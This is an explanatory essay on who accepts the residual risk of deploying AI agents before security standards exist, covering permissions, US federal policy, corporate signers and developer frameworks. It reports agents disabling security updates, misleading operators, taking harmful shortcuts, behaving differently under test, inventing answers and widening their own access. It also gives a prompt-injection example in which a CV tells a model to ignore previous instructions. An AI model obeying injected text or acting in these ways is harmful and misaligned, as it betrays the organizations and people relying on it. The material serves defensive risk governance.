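# How organizations accept residual risk when deploying AI agents ahead of security standards

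## Residual risk, AI agents and the missing security standards

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization has applied its safeguards. No safeguard works every time, so everyone who runs a computer system carries some residual risk, and in a well-run organization someone with authority decides whether the amount is tolerable. Security professionals call the recorded decision to go ahead risk acceptance. For most technology, that person can rely on a security standard, a published set of requirements that experts have agreed on and others recognize. AI agents are systems in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, in repeated steps, with limited human direction. They have spread through companies, critical infrastructure and defense before experts have agreed on such a standard for them, so whoever approves an agent today has to work out alone much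 of what a standard would specify.

An organization can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. For example, a clinic's nurses might carry laptops full of patient records on home visits, and a thief could steal a laptop and read the records. The clinic can avoid this risk by forbidding records to leave the building, but then the nurses have to work from memory. It can reduce the risk by encrypting the disks so that a thief can't read them without the password. It can transfer part of the risk by buying insurance that pays for lawyers and letters to patients, but the clinic still has the duty to protect the records and would take most of the blame for a theft. The clinic accepts the risk that remains after it has taken such measures.

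Some risk always remains after safeguards are in place. For example, a nurse may tape a laptop's password to the lid. A director who knows this accepts the residual risk by comparing it with the clinic's risk tolerance (the amount of risk the clinic has said it will bear for a given purpose) and signing a note that home visits will continue. If the director has never thought about laptops, the risk is the same but nobody has accepted it, and nobody will know to review it next year.

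Larger organizations record these decisions in a risk register, a running list of known risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends feeding departments' technology risk registers into one enterprise-wide risk profile so that senior leaders see the risks. This matters more for agents than for laptops, because an agent that one department approves may well act inside another department's systems.

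### What an agent is, and why its permissions matter

A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, while an AI agent takes actions itself. Ordinary software around the model, often called scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Given a goal, the model proposes an action. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model proposes the next action, until the task ends or someone stops it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the official US definition of an agent as a generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools for a range of discretionary actions. A notice in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence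 Systems* explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 told US departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so "Super Intelligence" in these titles means AI.

AI agents already do a variety of tasks. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, describes agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

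How much harm an agent can do depends first on its permissions, meaning the files, accounts and systems its tools can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national cybersecurity agencies, states that the privileges an organization assigns to an agent "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". It gives the example of a purchasing agent. An organization wants the agent to approve purchases and write to vendors without friction, so it grants broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The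 logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. If the agent had held narrow permissions, the compromised tool would have been a small problem.

An agent can do damage without an attacker. The agencies also describe an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they cause reboots. NIST, NSA and CISA call a serious case a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. Narrow permissions help with these failures too, because they limit the damage whatever the cause.

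*Back to the Future*, an August 27, 2026 blog post by NIST's identity specialists, describes people who give agents their own passwords, developers who run agents under a local user account with all of that user's rights, and others who equip agents with long-lived access keys that work for anyone who finds them. In each case the agent can do nearly everything its owner can, and the logs may not show which of the two acted. The post also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an orphaned credential. The agent's formal permissions are therefore a lower bound on its access, and whoever signs off on the risk should also consider what the agent could reach from where it runs.

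### Prompt injection

An attacker can often misuse an agent without breaking into any system, because writing something the agent will read may be enough. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in the material so that the AI model follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model treats this line as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to judge. An agent with access to an inbox or a web browser regularly processes text from strangers, and it can take actions as well as make recommendations.

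David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the post in December 2025 to correct a comparison with SQL injection that experienced security people tend to make. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly built site runs it. Engineers solved the problem with parameterized queries, in which the programmer writes the command beforehand and the database engine treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as a command. This works because a database keeps commands and values apart. A language model has no such separation because it receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

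Some researchers build detectors for injection attempts, some train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over text that merely looks like an instruction, and others mark untrusted text so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. David C objects that all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that does not make one. They make attacks harder but don't eliminate the vulnerability, so David C thinks it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

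This argument, which is hedged, rests on how language models work and not on any particular test result. Refuting it would take a model that enforces a boundary between instructions and data, which David C says current models do not do, and not just one that resists this year's attacks. He tells those who own the risk that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" and that no product or appliance will fully remove it. On this view, buyers have reason to be suspicious of a vendor who promises to stop prompt injection. Filters that block known phrases do little, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

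Organizations can still limit what a successful attack achieves. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that a less privileged person can trick into acting for them, and judging the impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Safeguards should therefore sit outside the model, in ordinary code that permits or refuses actions by fixed rules. David C's post quotes a simple version of this advice from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools the organization would give a stranger. This makes agents much less useful, because reading outside email and acting on it is a large part of what people want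 them for. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

The NCSC still takes this position. In August 2026, it urged organizations to use human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, or running the agent in a closed-off environment (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). These measures all limit damage or catch it early. The joint guidance likewise recommends injection filters and input checks, and states that such controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks.

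The history of SQL injection gives some reason to worry about deploying AI agents before security standards exist. The flaw dates from the 1990s. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults spread only after a decade of break-ins and leaks, even though the flaw could be fixed.

### What a security standard gives the person who signs

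The director of the clinic with the encrypted laptops knows nothing about cryptography and doesn't need to. US federal agencies buy encryption that meets a standard called FIPS 140, which lists what an encryption module must do. Accredited laboratories test products against the list by a published method. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then issue certificates, which buyers accept without ever having met the laboratory. The standard therefore gives the director an agreed list of safeguards, a way to test for them, and an assessor whose verdict other people respect. It also gives some protection if a certified product fails, because the director can show that a competent person would have made the same choice.

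Someone who signs for an agent has to find substitutes for what a security standard would provide. The list of controls is the easiest part to replace because there is plenty of published advice on agents, but choosing from that advice is hard. The six-agency guidance alone contains about a hundred recommended practices, from giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity to quarantining any request to delete logs, and the agencies do not say which of them are enough for a given use. The signer has to choose among them and write down why, including why some were left out.

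Testing an agent is harder than testing the laptop, for which the standard had already specified the test. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that current methods for evaluating agent security may give different results after small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly capture real conditions. They say these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also note that agents may behave differently when tested. A signer who relies on a test therefore needs to explain why its result should hold in the organization's own setting, with its own tools and data.

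The assessor may be the hardest to replace. An organization can ask an internal team to review an agent, or pay an outside firm, and either may do excellent work. But a customer, an insurer or a regulator has no particular reason to accept the verdict, since there is no shared yardstick behind it. Each of them may ask the questions again. Nor can the signer easily compare two vendors who have tested different things in different ways. (The US government's cloud program, FedRAMP, grew out of a similar need to reuse one assessment many times.)

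### Where agent standards stand in December 2026

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) closed some of the gap in December 2025, when it published a finished European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life cycle of an AI system, for everyone in the supply chain. The risks it addresses include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. A signer can reasonably ask a vendor whether its product meets the standard. But ETSI wrote it as a baseline for AI models and systems in general, so it is unlikely to settle how much authority a purchasing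 agent may hold.

Finished standards help agent security most in the area of identity, even though they were designed for other software. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and SPIFFE gives each piece of running software an identity that other systems can check. NIST recommends both for agents inside an enterprise and says the essentials, such as short-lived and tightly scoped credentials, are available now. An organization therefore can't blame missing standards for giving its agents shared passwords. Extensions that would carry a user's authority properly along a chain of agents are still emerging. Standards for consumer agents are further behind. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is in the early phase of looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user.

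Much of the work specific to agents is in draft. On November 9, 2026, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. NIST (2026) told subscribers that the draft concentrates on attacks on agent systems, and it is taking comments until December 18. A taxonomy gives attacks common names, so that testers and vendors can use the same term for the same attack. NIST's draft is meant to inform later standards, and a product cannot pass or fail it.

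NIST's identity work for agents is at an earlier stage. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), that consists largely of questions, such as what information an agent's identity has to include, whether the identity should last or expire with the task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. In June, NCCoE still listed the paper as a draft. The center has since begun a series of blog posts based partly on the public comments. The August post on credentials was the first, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) was the second, published on October 27.

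NIST's control overlays would probably help a signer most. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that US agencies already use, to one kind of system. NIST proposes five overlays for AI, including one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. An agency could build these into its existing approval process. The project page, last updated on October 20, 2026, offered an annotated outline only for the predictive AI overlay, dated January. The agent overlays were still concepts, with no drafts available.

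These projects are part of a wider effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched on February 17, 2026 to support industry-led standards, foster open protocols for agents, and fund and carry out research on agent security and identity. On its page for the initiative (*AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026), NIST commits to "voluntary guidelines" that inform industry's own standards, so even a complete set would not bind a private company. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect, especially in finance. A bank that accepts the risk of deploying an agent now may find in two years that its examiner is applying a NIST document that didn't exist when the bank made that decision.

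Organizations can already use voluntary guidance, including the October paper from NIST, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten practices for incidents with agents, from technical controls and monitoring to shutdown, recovery and public reporting. The three agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them. OWASP, a community project best known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, has published a Top 10 for agentic applications for 2026. The list is a good way to check whether a review has missed a known kind of attack, but it gives little guidance on how much protection is enough. In June OWASP added a maturity framework. Poireault (2026) reported in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* that it helps an organization compare how far its governance has developed with how far it has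 adopted agents, and adjust the governance to match.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on high-risk AI systems, including cybersecurity duties, and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. Being a European Standard does not by itself give ETSI's baseline this presumption, so following the baseline doesn't settle the legal question for a signer.

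### The joint guidance of six agencies

The joint guidance already quoted, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is the fullest official advice on whether to deploy agents at all. The US agencies CISA and NSA wrote it with the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is intended for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and deals mainly with agents built on large language models. The agencies advise organizations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than create a separate discipline for AI.

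ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from what an agent is allowed to access, as with the purchasing agent. Design and configuration risks come from how an organization sets up the agent. For example, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, and an attacker later uses the outdated approval to reach account functions that should require a new check each time. Behavior risks include agents taking harmful shortcuts, misleading their operators or following an attacker's prompt. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. In the agencies' example, a small coordination flaw makes several agents pass tasks back and forth until the system is under strain. One agent then invents an answer, and the agents downstream accept it as true.

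Accountability risks, the fifth category, bear most directly on risk acceptance. When planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to establish which component or design choice caused the error. A signer who accepted a risk in good faith may be unable to find out after an incident whether that risk caused it.

Their main advice is that organizations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". For repetitive work, they suggest looking at other solutions first, including dropping processes of little value. They give this advice because gaps in security tools and "the immaturity of relevant standards" amplify the risks. Until standards and test methods mature, they say, organizations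 should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Their more specific recommendations, such as phased deployment and human approval, follow from this.

This advice does not fit well with how agents are already used. The same document says at the outset that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense and support mission-critical work, which is hard to call low-risk. The agencies also set no threshold for "low-risk". They ask operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but two organizations could do that in good faith and draw the line in different places. The guidance is not binding, so an organization may use agents for riskier work. If it does, it is accepting a risk that the security agencies of five governments advised against, and it should record its reasons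 in writing. The agencies also tell organizations to define in policy who owns the risk of an agent, but they let each organization decide who that should be.

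## Who signs for the risk

The person who signs a risk acceptance rarely works alone. Others advise, some may have the power to refuse, and somebody has to answer for the decision after an incident. In the clinic with the laptops, the director does all of this. Large organizations divide these roles, so an agent that crosses departments, or affects people outside them, can easily end up with nobody responsible for its risk.

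### US agencies need two acceptances

In a US government agency, the authorizing official signs for the risk of running an ordinary computer system. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, created the rules for this role in Circular A-130. It defines the authorizing official as a senior official or executive with the authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. By granting formal permission, called an authorization to operate, the official explicitly accepts that risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation.

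The official bases the decision on an authorization package, which contains at least the system's security and privacy plans, assessments of the controls in those plans, and any plans for fixing known weaknesses. The people who prepare these documents advise the official, who can grant or refuse permission. An official who grants it takes responsibility for the consequences.

An authorization covers only what is inside the system's boundary, which agencies have a lot of freedom to set. It excludes connected systems that have their own authorizations. This works well enough for a payroll database. But suppose an agency gives an agent access to a mailbox, a case-management system and a payment system. Three officials may have authorized those systems years ago with human users in mind, and a fourth now authorizes the agent. Unless the fourth official consults the other three, nobody has considered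 what the agent could do with all of that access together.

Since April 2025, agencies have also had to accept the risk of how they use AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a policy known by its number, M-25-21, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, assess, mitigate and accept this risk. He encouraged agencies to pick officials who answer for the outcome of the work. For an agent that helps process loans, that would be someone who runs the loan program rather than someone in IT. Vought adds in a footnote that this acceptance is separate from the A-130 authorization and does not replace it.

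A loan agent needs the agreement of two officials with different concerns. The authorizing official worries about an attacker reaching applicants' tax records, while the program official worries about the agent turning down people who qualify. A prompt injection hidden in a loan application concerns them both, since it is a security flaw that produces a wrong decision. M-25-21 counts an adversary's manipulation of an AI system among the sources of AI risk, so the program official can't leave it entirely to the security staff. Still, each official could easily assume that the other had dealt with it.

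The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A use can still be high-impact if a human checks the output. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps in the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk and sign for it.

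The reviewer can criticize the deployment but has no stated power to block it. The agency's chief AI officer can decide at any time that a use is high-impact and has to meet the minimum practices. If it doesn't meet them, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

This definition doesn't fit agents well because it depends on what the output is used to decide, whereas much of an agent's security risk depends on what the agent can access. An agent that sorts an office's email probably isn't high-impact, although it reads messages from strangers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists email sorting among the common commercial uses that agencies may report collectively, along with generating code, booking travel and managing security controls. An agency must still report any of these uses separately if it finds that use high-impact. If it doesn't, the authorizing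 official's signature is the only one that the two OMB policies clearly require.

### Waivers and pilots

An agency that can't meet one of the minimum practices for high-impact AI can ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lets agencies either adopt the practices for high-impact hiring tools or request a waiver. The chief AI officer must assess the risk of the particular system in its context and find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper critical work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, and can revoke a waiver at any time.

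They must also report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification. Agencies may keep some AI uses out of their public inventories, but OMB still requires them to publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements they have waived for each.

Circular A-130 has a much stricter procedure for waiving its requirements than M-25-21 does. An agency has to ask OMB's director in writing, so someone outside the agency can refuse. The request has to say how long the waiver should last and include a plan for returning to full compliance. The agency also publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under M-25-21, the agency grants its own waiver and tells OMB afterwards, and it could extend the waiver indefinitely by certifying it each year.

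According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the policy, chief AI officers are also to be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". An official whose success depends on adoption has a reason to grant waivers. Publishing the summaries is the main check on this, but it only works if someone reads them.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People who deal with the AI must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. Vought sets no maximum size or length. Small pilots make sense for a tool that gives advice, because a bad answer affects only the few people who get it. The damage an agent can do depends little on how many people use it. A pilot with five users and write access to the whole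 payment system can do as much damage as a full deployment, so a chief AI officer who certifies one should limit its permissions as well as its users.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not respond.

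Most agencies did not mention any waivers, and the Department of Energy was one of the few that used one. Its chief AI officer had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But the inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver.

Agencies more often avoided the requirements by reclassifying a use. The Energy Department moved two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI records system. These changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But Copilot Studio is for building agents, and whether an agent is high-impact depends on what someone builds. A waiver lifts only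 the requirements it specifies, while reclassifying a use lifts them all, including the signature. The small number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies were complying.

In September, the tax inspector general, the internal watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported finding testing documents for only one of five AI cases, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Staff said they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. The agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). Because the signature is part of the impact assessment, nobody has properly accepted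 the risk of a high-impact use that has no assessment.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact AI uses by April. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, an AI governance board and a strategy for generative AI. OMB presumes that AI that decides federal loan applications is high-impact, and lending is a large part of the SBA's work. The agency's inventory is therefore worth rechecking, though none of this proves that it had mislabeled anything.

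Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had expected uneven results. Her paper *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) compared four agencies' compliance plans. Homeland Security required a written risk assessment for each waiver and a yearly re-evaluation. The General Services Administration sent waiver requests to both its chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders. The Department of Labor expected no waivers and had no separate process for them. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still writing its policy. Langevin accepts that agencies with different missions should weigh different risks, but thinks they should follow similar procedures, because otherwise the strength of a safeguard depends on an agency's staff and budget.

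### The argument over low-level sign-off

M-25-21 favors junior signers mainly because they are faster. Vought wants agency heads to delegate risk acceptance so that "swift action is possible", and describes the existing process as full of bottlenecks. Another good argument for junior signers is that they know the work better. The manager of a loan program knows what a normal application looks like, which errors staff would catch, and which would make an applicant lose a house. A deputy secretary with two hundred acceptances to sign would know none of this and would probably sign whatever the staff recommended. Delay can also reduce safety, since people who wait six months for an approved agent may start using an unapproved one.

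The main argument against letting a program manager accept an agent's risk is that the risk often extends beyond the manager's program. If an agent that processes loan applications can reach a shared payment system, the manager is accepting a risk for every other program that uses the system. The manager also gets the credit when applications move faster, but would bear only a small part of the losses from a breach. And if thirty managers each accept a modest risk from the same vendor's model, no one may notice that a single flaw would affect all thirty programs.

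Each side is right about some agents, so the level of the signer should depend on what the agent can reach. A program manager can reasonably sign for an agent that drafts summaries of files the program already owns. If the agent can move money or change records that other programs depend on, the signer should have authority over all the systems involved, or the owners of those systems should sign as well. Seniority alone doesn't fix bad paperwork, however. The IRS's test documents were missing, so even a cabinet secretary would have lacked the information in them.

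### Companies: owner, security chief, committee or board

Private companies mostly choose their own signers, and their choices vary. In McKinsey's global survey on AI, published in March 2025, 28% of respondents at organizations using AI said their chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% named the board. On average, two leaders shared the job. The survey asked about AI in general, before agents were common, and overseeing governance differs from signing for a particular agent. But when leaders share responsibility for oversight, it is more important to settle who below them signs for each agent.

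The owner of the business process, such as the head of purchasing, is usually the best person to sign for the risk, because they know the work, control the budget and can change the process or switch off the agent. However, the head of purchasing wants the agent to succeed and may not understand how a supplier's email could take control of it.

A chief information security officer understands the risk but doesn't get the benefit of the agent, and so can't really weigh one against the other. If security chiefs are asked to sign, some will refuse too often. Others will sign because the chief executive has already announced the launch, and then take the blame for a decision they didn't make. It usually works better for the security chief to give a written opinion and have the right to take a disagreement to someone more senior than the business owner.

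Committees bring together lawyers, privacy specialists and engineers, which is useful for an agent that works across departments. But when a committee approves an agent, it is hard to say afterwards who was responsible. A company can avoid this by letting the committee advise, or even veto, while one named person signs. Boards meet too rarely and know too little about particular systems to judge individual agents. They can set the company's risk tolerance, and they should look at the few agents that could threaten the whole business.

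Financial regulators let lower-level staff make most of these decisions but expect senior leaders to answer for them. New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies requires the highest-ranking executive and the security chief to sign a yearly filing that either certifies material compliance or admits that the company fell short. If the company lacks multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), the security chief can approve a compensating control in writing, which the company must review at least once a year. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. Under either rule, a bank can let its head of purchasing sign for an agent, but its leaders can't disclaim responsibility for the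 risk on the grounds that purchasing approved it.

Security chiefs worry about being personally liable for these decisions, and two American cases have shaped the debate. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole data on 57 million people. He received probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

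Both cases were about what the defendants allegedly hid from outsiders or told them, not about accepting a risk. A security chief who records an agent's known weaknesses and gets a proper signature is therefore in a fairly strong position, as long as the company isn't telling its customers that the agent is secure. The record could still hurt the company in court, and some lawyers will advise writing less down, but that would leave the security chief with no proof of having warned anyone.

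### AI developers approve the model first

Before any customer deploys an agent, the company that built its AI model has already accepted some risk by releasing the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI makes this decision. OpenAI tests the model, compares the results with dangerous-capability levels it set in advance, and judges whether the residual risk after safeguards is acceptable. If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

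OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts may contribute. OpenAI refers readers to its older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Under the April 2025 version, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. A board committee could review these decisions, and the board could reverse them. These arrangements may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

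OpenAI also treats staff use of a model separately from its public release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in a closed-off environment. After alignment tests, staff use it under close monitoring. The public then gets it with protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI requires one review before staff use and another before release. The internal review matters because an agent that works for the developer's own engineers may have access to valuable code and systems before any outsider knows the model exists. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and argues for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

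Other developers have assigned the decision differently. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year left the decision to an "appropriate" corporate governance body, which had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Anthropic's approach makes it clearer whom to ask when something goes wrong. A committee may be harder for one enthusiastic executive to sway, but outsiders can't easily tell who sat on it or who objected.

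At all three companies, the people who accept the risk work for the company that profits from the release. Outside assessors could help with this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with procedures for disputes and publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Whatever their access, the assessors only provide a second opinion, which the public may eventually get to read, and OpenAI still makes the decision.

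Customers shouldn't treat a developer's approval of a model as approval of their own agents. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. A purchasing agent that pays a fraudulent $80,000 invoice is far below that threshold. OpenAI also knows nothing about the customer's payment system, so whoever connected the agent to that system is responsible for the risk.

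### Agents that nobody signed for

All these arrangements assume that someone asks for approval. But an employee can install an agent in a few minutes and let it use the employee's own accounts, as the developers in NIST's August blog post did. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 20% of the 600 breached organizations it studied had had a breach involving "shadow AI", the security term for unapproved AI tools. That figure includes chatbots as well as agents, and the sample excluded companies without breaches.

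A company can also end up with an agent that no employee chose, when a vendor adds one to software the company has used for years and an administrator accepts the update. The approval on file was for a product that could not act on its own. OMB's concept of a "significant modification" is useful here. It means a change to an AI system or its use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. In the impact assessment for a high-impact use, a federal agency must explain how it will reassess the system after such a change. Agencies' inventories must also include AI embedded in other products. A company could adopt both practices fairly cheaply.

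A ban on unapproved agents works poorly if approval takes months. If a manager can approve a narrow, low-risk agent in a day, employees have less reason to hide what they are using, and the security team learns which agents exist. The company also needs a default risk owner for any agent it hasn't found yet. The obvious choice is the head of the department whose accounts the agent uses, because that person can cut off its access and has a reason to look for it.

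### Accepting risk on behalf of other people

A company that approves an AI purchasing agent bears the loss itself if the agent wastes money. But an official who approves an agent to decide benefits applications is accepting a risk that applicants will bear, usually without their knowledge. If the agent wrongly rejects an application, the applicant goes without benefits, and the official may never hear about it.

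van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, examine this problem for autonomous robots, and their argument applies to software agents too. They hold that residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited, if the organization can justify it, and if the judgment can change as new facts emerge. Limiting a risk is partly a matter of probability and severity, but also of who is exposed and whether the harm is reversible. Justifying it depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. A system might harm very few people and still be unjustifiable because those few are all vulnerable users who had no say. Nor does it settle the matter that people are using the system without complaint. They may lack information, or have no realistic alternative.

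An organization can't ask every affected person for consent, and refusing to deploy an agent can also harm people, for example if applicants wait four months for a decision because staff are overwhelmed. Vought sensibly requires impact assessments to cover the effects of not using AI as well as those of using it. But the official who compares these effects is still judging other people's losses and has an interest in the answer.

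Signers can do the most about redress. M-25-21 requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and to let users and the public send feedback. The 2024 rules it replaced went further, as Langevin points out, by requiring plain-language public notice and letting people opt out of some AI decisions that affected their rights. Langevin gives the example of a planned Medicare program that would use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Without notice, a patient may not know that AI influenced a refusal, and would then have little idea what to appeal.

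A private company has fewer such duties in most countries, and its contracts may limit what customers can recover. Its signer can still write down who would be harmed if the agent failed, whether they would find out, and how they could get the error corrected. The independent reviewer should check those answers from the point of view of the people who would be harmed. The company isn't ready to accept the risk for them if only they can notice a mistake and they have no one to report it to.

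## What evidence the signer needs

The person who signs for an agent usually hasn't built it and couldn't test it alone, so they rely on documents that other people prepare. US agencies have long prepared such documents for ordinary computer systems. They give the authorizing official an authorization package that includes a system description, a control assessment and a list of unresolved weaknesses. A private company could reasonably start from the same documents, but all of them need changes before they suit an agent.

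### What carries over from the authorization package

For a payroll system, the description lists the servers, the data, the people with accounts and the other systems that exchange data with it. An assessor who had no part in building the system then checks the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. For example, the assessor enters five wrong passwords to check that the account locks as described. Each control that fails goes on a list, which federal staff call a plan of action and milestones, with a deadline and the name of someone responsible.

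Much of this works for an agent too, because its servers, accounts and logs are ordinary ones that an assessor can check in the usual way. The AI model causes most of the difficulties.

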